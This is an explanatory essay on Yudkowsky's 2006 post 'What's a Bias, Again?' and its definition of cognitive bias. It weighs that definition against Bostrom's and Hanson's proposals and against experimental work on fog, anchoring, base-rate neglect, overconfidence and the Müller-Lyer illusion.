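# Yudkowsky's "What's a Bias, Again?" and its definition of cognitive bias

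## What dispute was the essay written to settle?

Eliezer Yudkowsky posted the short essay *… What's a Bias, Again?* in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about why people believe false things and how they might do better. It was largely a reply to two fellow contributors who had just posted their own definitions of bias. A cognitive bias usually means a predictable pattern of error in judgment, such as the tendency to overrate one's own abilities. Yudkowsky asked what separates such patterns from other ways of being wrong. He answered that biases come from the shape of people's mental machinery, rather than from limited computing power or the difficulty of getting information.

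The blog was less than a week old. An index of its posts, LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias*, has the first entries under 20 November 2006 and Yudkowsky's essay under 26 November. A 2011 repost in the *Rerunning the Sequences* series on LessWrong, the sister site to which Yudkowsky moved in 2009, gives 27 November instead. The host was the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, took applications from people who wanted to post. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice on another blog that week, lists Hal Finney and Peter McCluskey among the founders too. (Transhumanists favour using technology to extend human abilities.)

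In his founding notice, Hanson gave overconfidence and wishful thinking as examples of biases that distort belief, but he did not define bias. He also described a worse problem, which is that people easily convince themselves they have already corrected for their biases when they haven't. He proposed that contributors spend a bit less effort on each particular topic and a bit more on being less biased in general.

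Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had recently written a survey of the psychology of cognitive biases for a book that Bostrom was co-editing. In that draft, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), he followed psychologists' usual account, in which mental shortcuts often give good approximate answers but also produce "systematic errors called biases".

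### The psychologists' account

The formula goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a small number of heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard calculation with an easier judgment. These shortcuts usually work well but sometimes lead to large, predictable errors.

Their first illustration is that people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. The rule has some validity, because more distant objects in the same scene do look less sharp. But haze blurs near objects too, so people often overestimate distances in poor visibility, and they often underestimate them in very clear air. Averaging the estimates of a hundred observers would not help much, because they would all be using the same rule in the same haze. The error is systematic because it leans in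 one direction, and averaging reduces only random scatter.

Research supports the fog half of the example. In earlier daytime studies, people's spoken distance estimates were 20–30% higher in fog than in clear weather. In *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the effect without spoken estimates. Twenty people in virtual-reality headsets saw a ball 5 to 50 metres away, sometimes through fog. Each person then turned around and moved a basketball, in clear air, until it seemed as far away as the ball had. People placed the basketball farther away when the fog was thicker, though in this first experiment only the thickest fog differed reliably from no fog.

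Tversky and Kahneman claimed that judgments of probability go wrong in the same way. With the availability heuristic, for example, people judge how common something is by how easily instances come to mind. Most people guess that more words begin with *r* than have *r* as their third letter, because words that begin with *r* are easier to think of, but words with *r* in third place are actually more common.

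In another shortcut, representativeness, people judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how closely he resembles its stereotype. In one experiment, subjects read brief personality sketches supposedly drawn from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some learned that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others learned the reverse. By Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the first pool, because the starting odds are 0.7/0.3 there and 0.3/0.7 in the second. Yet the two groups gave essentially the same answers. When the sketch was too bland to favour either profession, both groups put the chance of an engineer at one half. With no sketch at all, they correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3.

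In their closing discussion, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that these errors do not come from wishful thinking or other motives. Several of the severe errors occurred even though the experimenters had encouraged accuracy and rewarded correct answers. Experienced researchers made similar errors when they thought intuitively.

That notion of bias was workable for laboratory psychologists, who could find a predictable error and then find the shortcut behind it. A group of people who wanted to become less biased also had to decide which of their many errors to fix.

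### Bostrom's case against "avoidable"

Hanson had remarked in passing that bias is "just avoidable systematic error". Bostrom criticized this definition in *What exactly is bias?* (25 November 2006). He described a woman who has never heard of overconfidence and who, without strong evidence, wrongly rates herself above average on most things. Her mistake was avoidable only in the sense that she could have found information she lacked. If that is enough for bias, Bostrom argued, then people are biased whenever they lack information that bears on some broad subject, and Socrates was biased simply because he knew no evolutionary theory, neuroscience or physics.

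The Socrates example is a little unfair to Hanson, because Socrates could not have avoided his ignorance of neuroscience. A present-day adult who has never opened a biology book would have been a better example for Bostrom to use. His objection would still hold, since such a person is ignorant but most people would hesitate to call him biased.

Bostrom then changed the woman's situation. In the new version, she learns about overconfidence but, for some deep psychological reason, cannot shake off the illusion. Her error is now unavoidable, but it is still in the same direction, and Bostrom still wanted to call it a bias. The avoidability test therefore counts plain ignorance as a bias but excludes an incurable illusion, which seems backwards.

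Bostrom tentatively suggested that what makes someone biased is instead a "non-rational factor" that consistently tilts her beliefs about some subject the same way. This defines bias by what produces the error rather than by the error itself. On his account, someone who is wrong across a whole subject because she reasoned from a false general assumption is not biased if her evidence made that assumption plausible. But someone who thinks highly of herself without evidence, because of a psychological mechanism that evolved to impress others, is biased even if she happens to be above average on most things and her belief is therefore true.

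Vanity can lead to an accurate belief, since a push in one direction can easily bring someone nearer the truth if another error already runs the other way. In Dong and colleagues' experiment with virtual fog, people on the whole judged targets beyond 15 metres to be closer than they were. Fog that pushed their answers outward would have offset part of that error, and anyone who scored bias by accuracy alone would have missed the push.

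One commenter on the new definition asked why a bias had to point in a particular direction, since a person who chose beliefs at random to look decisive would surely be biased too. Another thought that a habit of avoiding articles about science, formed through boredom long ago, should count as a bias. The reply was that general laziness makes people less accurate overall without skewing their beliefs. Bostrom suggested an amended definition, in which a bias is a factor that systematically shapes beliefs and whose function is neither accuracy nor saving intellectual resources. This excludes laziness and lack of time, but it also seems to exclude the textbook cases, because heuristics exist to save effort. If the clarity rule exists to give quick estimates of distance, for example, its errors in fog would not be biases under this definition.

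In a later post, *Towards a typology of bias*, Bostrom accepted a use of the word "bias" that he had earlier thought too broad. He sorted biases by their source and included both errors from quick heuristics and errors from avoidable ignorance across a broad domain, though he added that there is no sharp line between bias from ignorance and simple error. He thought the most typical biases come from beliefs that serve some social function at the expense of truth, a view close to Hanson's.

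### Hanson's "cheaply avoidable error"

Hanson posted his own proposal, *To the barricades! Against … what exactly?* (2006), on 26 November. He wanted a definition that would make the group's purpose clear, and he based it on an account of what beliefs do.

Hanson defines a belief as an attitude that estimates a truth, and its error as the distance between the two. If human minds did nothing except reduce error, each person would already be minimising a weighted average of their errors, as far as their time, money and information allowed, and a blog devoted to reducing error would have little to add. But beliefs also serve other purposes, above all getting other people to like and respect us. Overconfidence is his main example, since thinking better of ourselves leads others to think better of us. The resulting belief is false, and people are badly placed to notice the distortion in themselves.

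This gave Hanson his reason for optimism. Someone who cares more than most about truth, and is willing to be a little less admired, has an easy remedy that most people decline to use. She can remember to be more modest and join a group whose norms encourage modesty. Both take less effort than studying her own abilities in detail. So Hanson proposed that "bias" on the blog should usually mean "cheaply avoidable error". When more precision was needed, it would mean the sort of belief error that a person can especially avoid by sacrificing the other functions of belief.

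Yudkowsky admitted that "overcoming error" would have been a more literal name for the project, but it would not have conveyed why he expected the project to work. He thought the technical definitions of bias as "systematic" deviation had a related problem. They identify only a pattern of error, so someone could respond that bias is not obviously anyone's fault or obviously correctable.

The argument is persuasive for vanity but fits the laboratory findings much less well. People don't ignore base rates, such as the proportion of engineers in a pool, in order to be liked, and Tversky and Kahneman had said explicitly that motives did not explain their results. Hanson's looser phrase may cover such errors, if remembering to check the base rates counts as easy, but his stricter one excludes them.

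Under *To the barricades!* a commenter, apparently Hal Finney, objected to the word "cheaply". If bias is error that one can avoid cheaply, he asked, what should people call error that takes more effort to avoid, why is that kind acceptable, and how much effort must a correction take before nobody needs to care about it? He thought the group would do better to state its goal positively, as minimising error in belief. People would then naturally attend to the errors that offered the best return on effort. Hanson replied that reducing error usually has an opportunity cost, and that he was interested in methods with a lower cost than usual. His reply explains why he used the word but does not give the threshold Finney had asked for, and the effort a correction takes may vary with the person and the topic.

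Others questioned the same point. One commenter asked whether "cost" meant computation or reputation. Another pointed out that a bias about something very important would be worth a great effort to remove, so ease of removal could hardly be what made it a bias. Bostrom returned to his example of someone whose belief is accurate by accident. In this version, a man named Brown, who is prejudiced against people with red hair, thinks a particular red-haired man is stupid, and the man is in fact stupid. Hanson conceded that "tendency toward belief error" might be better wording than "belief error".

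The dispute was mild. Hanson thought his position and Bostrom's were very close, and they were in cases where a belief serves to impress other people. Yudkowsky's essay followed within about a day. It names neither man, but its remark that biases "may not be cheap to correct" directly contradicts Hanson's proposal, and its mention of Plato's ignorance of General Relativity is recognisably a version of Bostrom's Socrates example. The essay took up the question, left open by both proposals, of whether to define a bias by the pattern of its errors, by how easily they can be corrected, or by their causes.

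## What does Yudkowsky count as a bias, and is that the same as systematic error?

Yudkowsky defined bias by its cause, but he thought "What is bias?" was the wrong question to start with. The longer version of *… What's a Bias, Again?* starts from truth, which he describes as a narrow target. A guesser has a fair chance with a yes-or-no question such as "Does she love me?" But E = mc² is one point in the space of all possible equations, and someone who picked an equation at random would be about as likely to hit it as to win a lottery. Being wrong is therefore normal, and we need to explain how anyone ever gets things right.

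This is a good argument about open-ended questions, but some of the errors that psychologists study come from questions with only two answers. When people guess whether *r* is more common as the first or the third letter of a word, most are wrong, though random guessing would be right half the time. The number of possible answers can't explain a score worse than chance. Something must be pushing people towards the wrong answer, and Yudkowsky goes on to describe influences of this kind.

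Yudkowsky observes that the obstacles between people and the truth fall into groups. Some arise because information is hard to get, and others because computing power is limited. The obstacles in another large group seem to have something distinctive in common, and people call them "biases".

Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this group had a tidy definition. He wrote that a scientist just starting to investigate fire would do better to point at a campfire than to define fire as the release of phlogiston, the substance early chemists wrongly thought burning things gave off. Similarly, one might point to overconfidence, neglect of base rates and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone) and say "Stuff like that." Whoever summarised the essay for LessWrong's index of the blog took this to be his main point, and wrote that observed patterns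 of error define biases better than an actual definition does. But Yudkowsky then gives a definition that isn't about patterns of error.

### Three origins

On Yudkowsky's definition, biases differ from the other obstacles because they come from "the shape of our own mental machinery", meaning the evolved processes by which people form beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. For example, someone who judges how common a word is by how easily it comes to mind may have plenty of machinery but be relying on the wrong cue. This is different from having too little machinery, as when someone can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head.

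Yudkowsky suggests three ways in which evolution could have produced such machinery. First, some of it may have evolved for purposes that work against accuracy, such as winning political arguments. A man who sincerely believes his own side's exaggerations may argue better than one who knows they are exaggerations. Second, some machinery may produce beliefs without regard to whether they are true. People feel an urge to believe what those around them believe, because it helps them get along, so the truth of their beliefs depends on whether their neighbours are right.

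The third origin is the one familiar from psychology, a useful heuristic that produces errors as a side effect. Yudkowsky adds that the availability heuristic "is not itself a bias" but gives rise to biases, although he listed it among his examples a little earlier.

The first two origins are close to Hanson's view that beliefs serve social purposes, and the third includes the laboratory findings that Hanson's stricter definition left out. Yudkowsky introduces the evolutionary stories with "perhaps" and offers no evidence for them, but the definition doesn't depend on them much. It requires that an error come from the shape of machinery that all humans share, and a different account of how that machinery evolved would work equally well.

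Yudkowsky counts an error as a bias even before anyone has identified it. He says an error of Plato's was a bias "whether Plato was ever warned of it or not". An earlier passage seems to make discovery a condition. Yudkowsky writes there that our brains do something wrong, and that we call it a bias only after someone, through a lot of experiment or hard thought, identifies the problem in terms that deliberate reasoning can grasp. Given the remark about Plato, the discovery affects only when people start using the word.

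### Plato and the exclusions

Yudkowsky also excludes errors that come from the content of a mind, such as a false belief or an adopted moral duty, and calls these mistakes. He excludes errors caused by damage to one person's brain or absorbed from culture, because the machinery he means is "humanly universal".

Yudkowsky uses Plato as an example. He says Plato's ignorance of General Relativity was not a bias, since Plato had no way to get the information. He then considers why Plato, himself a philosopher, might have believed that philosophers would make better kings. The belief was a bias if it came from a universal instinct for self-promotion, but not if Plato held it because his father taught him that everyone has a duty to push their own profession into government, or because he sniffed too much glue as a child.

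The father's lesson illustrates two exclusions at once, because it is an adopted moral duty and might also be a local custom. Plato's error is a plain mistake if the father invented the rule himself, but it is cultural if all of Athens taught it. Yudkowsky gives no version of the example for limited computing power. In one such version, Plato might have tried to compare how cities would fare under philosophers, generals and merchants, found too many consequences to follow, and settled on philosophers after working through a few.

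Plato's belief is the same in each of these stories, and only its origin differs. This makes the definition clear in principle but hard to apply, because nobody can find out whether Plato got the belief from his instincts or from his father. The definition also seems to cover true beliefs, as Bostrom's does. Even if philosophers do make the best kings, a Plato who believed it out of self-promotion would have believed it if they didn't.

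Plato, like Socrates in *What exactly is bias?*, could not have learned the science he lacked. A modern adult who doesn't know physics could learn it, but her ignorance still doesn't count as a bias, because learning physics takes time and effort, which are part of the cost of information.

But people sometimes lack information because of their mental machinery. A commenter on Bostrom's post pointed out that self-deception works partly, and perhaps mainly, by making people lazy about gathering facts that might change their minds. A philosopher who never reads about the failures of philosophers in government lacks information, but if the reason is a universal instinct for self-promotion, Yudkowsky's definition should count him as biased.

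Yudkowsky writes that biases may be hard to correct and "may not even be correctable." *To the barricades!* defines bias as "cheaply avoidable error," which would make an uncorrectable bias a contradiction in terms. Yudkowsky agrees here with Bostrom, who also counted incurable illusions as biases.

Yudkowsky also says that mistakes are much easier to correct than biases, once people have noticed them for themselves. If he is right, the two definitions can classify errors in opposite ways. A false belief that someone could fix by looking up a fact takes little effort to avoid, so it fits Hanson's looser phrase, but Yudkowsky calls it a mistake. A stubborn illusion is a bias for Yudkowsky but not for Hanson. Yudkowsky gives no evidence that mistakes are easier to correct. His claim also covers only mistakes that people have noticed, and many people hold false political beliefs for life without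 noticing that they are false.

### The longer and shorter texts

Readers now meet the essay in two forms. The longer one belongs to the first, digital-only edition of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), the book made from Yudkowsky's blog essays. The shorter one, *What's a Bias?*, is on LessWrong. It has the same definition, the same three origins and the same Plato example, but it opens with the availability heuristic and scope insensitivity, which is the failure of people's concern to grow with the size of a problem. (People will not pay anything like a hundred times as much to save 200,000 birds as to save 2,000.)

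The shorter LessWrong version leaves out the narrow-target argument and the remark that biases may not be correctable. Someone who reads only that version therefore misses the reason for treating error as normal and the clearest disagreement with Hanson.

The shorter text also attributes the distinction between biases and mistakes to cognitive science, while the longer text presents it only as how "we" use the words. Neither version names a cognitive scientist who makes this distinction, and it is not part of Tversky and Kahneman's formula, so it is safer to treat it as Yudkowsky's own.

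The shorter text probably dates from December 2018. In *Announcing a new edition of "Rationality: From AI to Zombies"* (2018), Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reported that it had "substantially reorganized and rewritten" the opening group of essays, which includes this one. The editors wanted to help new readers and worried less than before about staying faithful to the original posts.

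The comments on LessWrong also suggest that the article was revised. One reader wondered whether a judge who takes money from one side is making a "mistake" in Yudkowsky's sense. Another replied that such a judge is biased but has no cognitive bias, and that the article would have been clearer if it had used the term "cognitive bias" at the start. The present text uses the term in its first paragraph, and it warns against confusing it with everyday talk of prejudiced people, so the complaint must have been about an earlier wording.

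An undated summary in the LessWrong wiki's *Article summaries* begins with the point that there are many more ways to miss the truth than to find it, so an earlier web version probably had the narrow-target argument. The central phrase, "the shape of our mental machinery", also seems to be old, because a reader quoted it in the opening exchange of comments. He was replying to Hanson, who had said that it was "damn hard" to define their subject precisely and that he would focus on concrete examples of bias instead. The reader asked why defining bias by its origin should be less precise than describing bias itself. Hanson answered that he hadn't meant to call Yudkowsky's approach inferior to his own, only that every approach ran into problems when one tried to make it more precise. This evidence doesn't establish the exact wording of November 2006, and neither surviving text is a safe guide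 to it.

### Systematic and random error

In both versions, Yudkowsky defines bias by its cause. He mentions "systematic errors" only when he discusses heuristics, and his definition doesn't require errors to lean in one direction. He discussed the difference between systematic and random error in 2007, in a series of posts on different meanings of the word "bias".

In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimator's average value and the true value, an estimator being any rule for turning data into a guess. Let X be the true value and Y the estimate, which varies from one attempt to the next, and write E[ ] for the average over many attempts. Then:

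E[(X − Y)²] = (X − E[Y])² + E[(E[Y] − Y)²]

The left-hand side is the expected squared error. On the right, the first term is the bias squared and the second is the variance, which measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. The equation holds because every error is the sum of a fixed part, X − E[Y], and a varying part, E[Y] − Y. Squaring that sum and taking the average gives the two terms on the right plus twice the average product of the parts. That average product is zero because the varying part averages to zero.

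Yudkowsky's example is a poll of Americans about the height of the Emperor of China, who is 200 cm tall. If every American believes that he is 180 cm tall, every answer is 20 cm too low and the squared error is always 400. If their beliefs instead vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 10 cm, one person might say 190 and another 170. Their squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500, the earlier 400 plus 10² = 100 for the scatter. Averaging a great many answers gets rid of the 100 but not the 400.

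An error can be entirely systematic without being a bias in Yudkowsky's sense. Suppose these Americans all learned the figure of 180 cm from the same faulty schoolbook. Their error is systematic, but it comes from a false belief that a better schoolbook would correct, and Yudkowsky's essay classes such an error as a mistake rather than a bias.

People can also be biased without causing a systematic error in their group's ranking. Suppose a city has ten professions of equal size, and everyone judges accurately except that they overrate their own profession's fitness to rule by 10 points out of 100, from the same instinct that Yudkowsky imagines in Plato. Each profession's average rating across the city rises by one point, so the city as a whole still ranks the professions correctly even though every citizen is biased. But a researcher who looked only at people's ratings of their own professions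 would find a systematic error of 10 points, which averaging would not remove.

A method with statistical bias can still give better estimates than one without it. If another method of estimating the Emperor's height had no statistical bias but a standard deviation of 30 cm, its expected squared error would be 900, compared with 500 for the biased poll. Yudkowsky discussed this trade-off in one of the 2007 posts. According to the LessWrong wiki, he added that statistical bias might be useful in this way but cognitive biases are not.

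In another post of the series, *Inductive Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky discussed the assumptions a learner needs in order to draw any conclusion from data. Suppose someone draws three red balls in a row from an urn of ten. If she knew beforehand that the urn held five red and five white balls, she should put the chance of another red at 2/7. If she knew only that each ball had the same unknown chance of being red, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, she should put it at 4/5. Her estimate before the first draw would be one half in both cases, but the same three draws lower it in the first case and raise it in the second.

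Yudkowsky called inductive bias "a systematic direction in belief revisions" and thought it good to have if the assumptions are correct. He told a commenter that cognitive biases are not like inductive biases, and he was discussing the subject because the shared name had confused people.

### When random error looks like overconfidence

Overconfidence is one of the examples Yudkowsky refers to with "Stuff like that", but random error alone can produce at least the appearance of it. Psychologists had two sets of results that seemed to contradict each other. In experiments on how people revise their opinions, researchers found that people's stated probabilities were too cautious compared with the objective ones. In calibration experiments, researchers grouped answers by how sure people said they were and counted how many were right. People who said they were 90% sure were typically right only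 70 to 80% of the time.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, traced the conflict to how the two groups analysed their data. Researchers studying opinion revision averaged the probabilities people stated for each objective probability. Those studying calibration measured how often people were right at each probability they stated. When Erev and colleagues applied both methods to the same data, the first showed underconfidence and the second showed overconfidence.

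For example, suppose a weather forecaster considers 100 days with a 90% chance of rain and another 100 with a 10% chance. He knows the right figure every time, but on ten days in each group he writes down the other number by mistake.

- On the days when the chance of rain really is 90%, he writes "90%" ninety times and "10%" ten times. His forecasts average 82%, so he looks underconfident.
- He writes "90%" on 100 days in all, made up of ninety days with a 90% chance of rain and ten with a 10% chance. It should rain on about 81 + 1 = 82 of them, so he looks overconfident.

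The forecaster in this story has perfect private beliefs, and his slips are as likely to raise a forecast as to lower it. Neither vanity nor a faulty heuristic is involved. But the 8-point gap would persist over thousands of days, so averaging, the usual remedy for random error, would not remove it.

Random error alone can produce this pattern, but real people may also be overconfident for other reasons. Researchers have since developed a method for separating real bias from the effect of random error. Overconfidence is a bias in Yudkowsky's sense only if it comes from the shape of our mental machinery, and a gap between confidence and accuracy is not enough evidence of that. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella doesn't need to know the cause, only that the chance of rain is 82% when this forecaster writes "90%".

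## Can flawed machinery be told apart from limited computing power, false belief and culture?

Yudkowsky's definition is only useful if people can tell one source of error from another. A commenter on *What's a Bias, Again?* asked whether there is a well-defined difference between the shape of someone's mental machinery and its limited computing power. The question is a good one because a mind with little computing power needs different methods from a mind with plenty. Someone who judges how common a word is by how easily it comes to mind may do so only because counting the words in a dictionary would take her weeks.

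Researchers can try to separate flawed machinery from limited computing power by giving people more time to think, or a better reason to use the time they have. This should reduce errors that come from too little thinking but leave errors that come from thinking in the wrong way about the same. Psychologists have tried this with anchoring, people's tendency to give answers too close to a number they have just considered.

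### Anchoring and the cost of thinking

In the best-known demonstration, from their 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at. Then they asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number on the wheel and adjust it too little. The subjects had watched the wheel spin and had no reason to think its number had anything to do with Africa, so this looks like a clear case of flawed machinery.

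Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested another explanation, that people stop adjusting early because thinking takes time. In their model, a person repeatedly considers a small change to her current guess, and is more likely to make it if the new number seems more plausible. Early adjustments help most because each one removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining error, but all adjustments take the same amount of time. A resource-rational person, who makes the best use of limited time and computing power, therefore stops before the error is gone.

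For example, suppose someone's first guess is 16 minutes too low and each adjustment halves the error. She loses 1 point for each minute of error and 3 points for each adjustment.

- With no adjustments she loses 16 points.
- With one she loses 8 + 3 = 11.
- With two she loses 4 + 6 = 10.
- With three she loses 2 + 9 = 11.

She should stop after two adjustments, when her answer is still 4 minutes too low. If she instead lost 4 points for each minute of error, she should make four adjustments, and her answer would be 1 minute too low.

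The remaining error is systematic because it leans towards the first guess, but thinking longer would have left her worse off. If anchoring works like this, Yudkowsky's definition seems to exclude it, because the error comes from limited computing power. Lieder and colleagues concluded that anchoring "might not be a cognitive bias after all."

This explains why people stop early, but not why they start from a number on a wheel. Lieder and colleagues mention that people may take a number in a question as a hint about the answer. That is reasonable when an estate agent asks whether you would pay more than £300,000 for a flat, but not when the number comes from a wheel. So even if the model is right, the wheel experiment may involve both kinds of obstacle: a badly chosen starting point and too little time spent moving away from it.

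### The bus experiment

To test the model, Lieder and colleagues recruited 30 people online and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. The other 24 predicted when a commuter would leave on a bus, given the timetable, ten past departure times and the time he reached the stop. They started each prediction with 100 points, worth one cent in total. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. Everyone did rounds with neither penalty, with each penalty alone, and with both.

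The researchers inferred a first guess, a delay of about 7.5 minutes, from the pattern of the answers, and then calculated how far people had moved from it towards the true departure time. Charging for time cut this adjustment from 50.7% of the distance to 31.0%, while charging for errors raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%. In a second experiment, with 43 people after exclusions, the researchers supplied the anchor by first asking whether the commuter would leave before or after a stated time.

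| Condition | Adjustment from people's own first guess | Adjustment from a supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Time free, errors free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Time free, errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Time costly, errors costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |

The 57.8% looks like a problem for the model, because people went little more than halfway even though errors were penalized and time wasn't. Part of the explanation may be that a computer drew each departure time at random, so even an ideal forecaster couldn't have gone the whole way.

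To see how much this could matter, suppose that on half of all mornings the commuter catches the first bus, which leaves 4 minutes late on average. On the other half he takes a later one, which leaves on average 20 minutes after the first was due. Actual departures scatter around each average with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. An ideal forecaster who can tell which bus he will catch always answers 4 or 20. Lieder and colleagues measured adjustment by the slope of people's predictions against the actual times. For this forecaster, the slope equals the variance of her predictions divided by the variance of the actual times, because the remaining scatter is unrelated to what she predicts:

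8² / (8² + 6²) = 64/100 = 64%

She has no anchor and has made no adjustments, but by this measure she appears to start from a guess of 12 minutes, the overall average, and stop 64% of the way to the truth. Similarly, Erev and colleagues found that random error alone produced what looked like overconfidence. Lieder and colleagues give no ideal score for the real bus task, so 57.8% could be far below the ideal or very close to it.

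The differences between conditions are more trustworthy, since the departure times were equally random in all of them. But they aren't strong evidence for this model. When errors carry no penalty and every second loses points, it makes sense to click anywhere at once, and almost any theory on which people respond to rewards predicts less careful answers. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that, with only two levels of each penalty, they couldn't tell gradual adjustment from a switch between fast and slow thinking.

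The second experiment gives better evidence that people really were anchoring. They predicted an average delay of 12.06 minutes after a question with a late time in it and 10.03 minutes after one with an early time, which random departures can't explain. The costs again had the predicted effects, though smaller ones. (The article's text says that charging for errors raised adjustment from 31.2% to 34.2%, but the four conditions average to about 27% and 38%.)

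Researchers still dispute whether people adjust in small steps at all. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor. This is a bigger problem for the traditional account than for Lieder and colleagues' model, in which people can step backwards as well as forwards.

### A month's income for the right answer

If people anchor because thinking isn't worth the trouble, a large enough reward should make them anchor less. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions without a bonus, then two of a different type for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130). The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

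For the anchoring questions, the researchers used the last digit of each student's phone number to set the anchor at about 20 or about 80. Students then said, for instance, whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave an estimate. With the small bonus, each extra point on the anchor raised the average estimate by 0.49 points, so students with the high anchor answered about 30 points higher. With the large bonus, students spent 24% longer on each question, and each extra point on the anchor raised the average estimate by 0.51 points. The study was large, but not large enough to rule out that the large bonus reduced the anchor's effect by perhaps a third.

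Enke and colleagues describe this as a direct test of Lieder's mechanism and say that the mechanism fails, which may be a little strong. They paid only for answers within 2 points of the truth, so a student who moved from 40 points off to 20 points off gained nothing, whereas every improvement in accuracy counted in the bus experiment. The bus participants had also seen past departures and got feedback after every prediction, while a student who knows nothing about Jupiter has little to adjust towards. Still, the results are awkward for a theory that predicts more adjustment when accuracy is worth more, because people responded to a prize of one cent and not to one of $130.

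The other tasks are stronger evidence that some errors don't come from a lack of effort. In one, students read that 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and that 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without it test positive. They had to give the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. The answer is 0.8 / (0.8 + 9.5), or about 7.8%, and the arithmetic is easy for a university student with a pencil. Only 11% of answers to questions of this kind came within 5 percentage points of the correct one, and the larger bonus didn't help.

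The large bonus clearly improved answers to only one type of question, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind at once. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 shillings, not 10. The share of correct answers to such questions rose by about 10 percentage points. Since the bonus gave people more reason to think, this result suggests that some of the errors about the bat and ball come from too little thinking, while neglect of base rates seems to come from something else. Enke and colleagues suggest that people lacked "the right way of looking at the problem."

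### False beliefs that everyone holds

Not knowing how to look at a problem could be ignorance. Students who have never learned Bayes' rule lack information, and on Yudkowsky's definition that isn't a bias. But when Enke and colleagues gave the same students the problem as counts of women, with a diagram, instead of percentages, correct answers rose from 11% to 26%, although the students had learned no new rule. Their difficulty depended partly on how the numbers were presented, which sounds like a fact about machinery.

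The line between machinery and belief is harder to draw for biases about oneself and other people. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, argue that many biases, which psychologists have mostly studied separately, combine a basic belief with a general tendency to process information in ways that fit what one already believes. They list six such beliefs:

- My experience is a reasonable reference.
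- I make correct assessments of the world.
- I am good.
- My group is a reasonable reference.
- My group is good.
- People's attributes, and not their circumstances, shape outcomes.

One bias they cover is the hostile media bias, in which supporters of opposing sides each find the same news report slanted against them. A woman who believes she sees the world correctly will think that a report giving equal time to the other side is giving equal time to falsehoods. Her opponent believes the same about himself, so he reaches the opposite conclusion in the same way. This belief also explains why people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves.

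Fitting new information to old beliefs protects people from bad evidence when the old beliefs are well founded. If the thermometer in your living room reads 60°C, you're right to doubt the thermometer. The problem in the news example may therefore lie mostly in the woman's belief about herself. If so, the hostile media bias would be a mistake in Yudkowsky's sense, not a bias.

But Oeberst and Imhoff think that at least some of these beliefs are probably widespread among humans. If nearly everyone believes "I am good" without having been taught it, the belief looks more like part of the machinery than like something they learned. Yudkowsky partly allows for this in *What's a Bias?*, where he adds that the source of a mistake, "or the source of the source of the mistake", may turn out to be a bias. The woman's false belief would then be a mistake, and the instinct behind it would be a bias.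 The two terms remain distinct, but her judgment of the news report results from both the mistake and the bias, so it can't be clearly classified as either.

Oeberst and Imhoff offer their framework for discussion, as a simpler way to organise existing findings. It doesn't cover everything. For example, none of the six beliefs has an obvious connection with the wheel of fortune.

### Does a bias have to appear in every society?

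Yudkowsky also excludes errors that people absorb from their culture from his definition of bias. Another commenter on *What's a Bias?* objected that the cause of an error can be hard to trace. People would call an error a bias until someone found a society without it, and would then have to decide that it had never been one. The commenter asked whether the distinction was worth making if nobody knew the cause. Someone replied that it could at least mark an error whose cause needed further study.

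For a while psychologists seemed to have found a case of this kind in the Müller-Lyer illusion. A line with fins that open outwards at its ends looks longer than an equal line with fins that fold back over it. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues showed the figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups around the world. The illusion was strong among Americans in Evanston, Illinois, and close to absent among San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa. Segall's team suggested that people learn to see it by growing up among carpentered corners. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues used this as a leading example in arguing that psychologists rely too much on Western subjects, and called the illusion "a kind of culturally evolved by-product."

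Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this is almost certainly false. In one experiment they cite, guppies raised in a tank with gravel and plants learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When researchers showed them the Müller-Lyer figure, they swam to the line that looks longer to people. In another study, surgeons in India removed cataracts from nine children who had apparently been blind since birth. All nine saw the illusion when doctors took off the eyepatch two days later. Henrich and colleagues have since objected that nine is a small number, but if the children had been guessing, the chance of all nine answering as the illusion predicts on even a single figure would have been 1 in 512.

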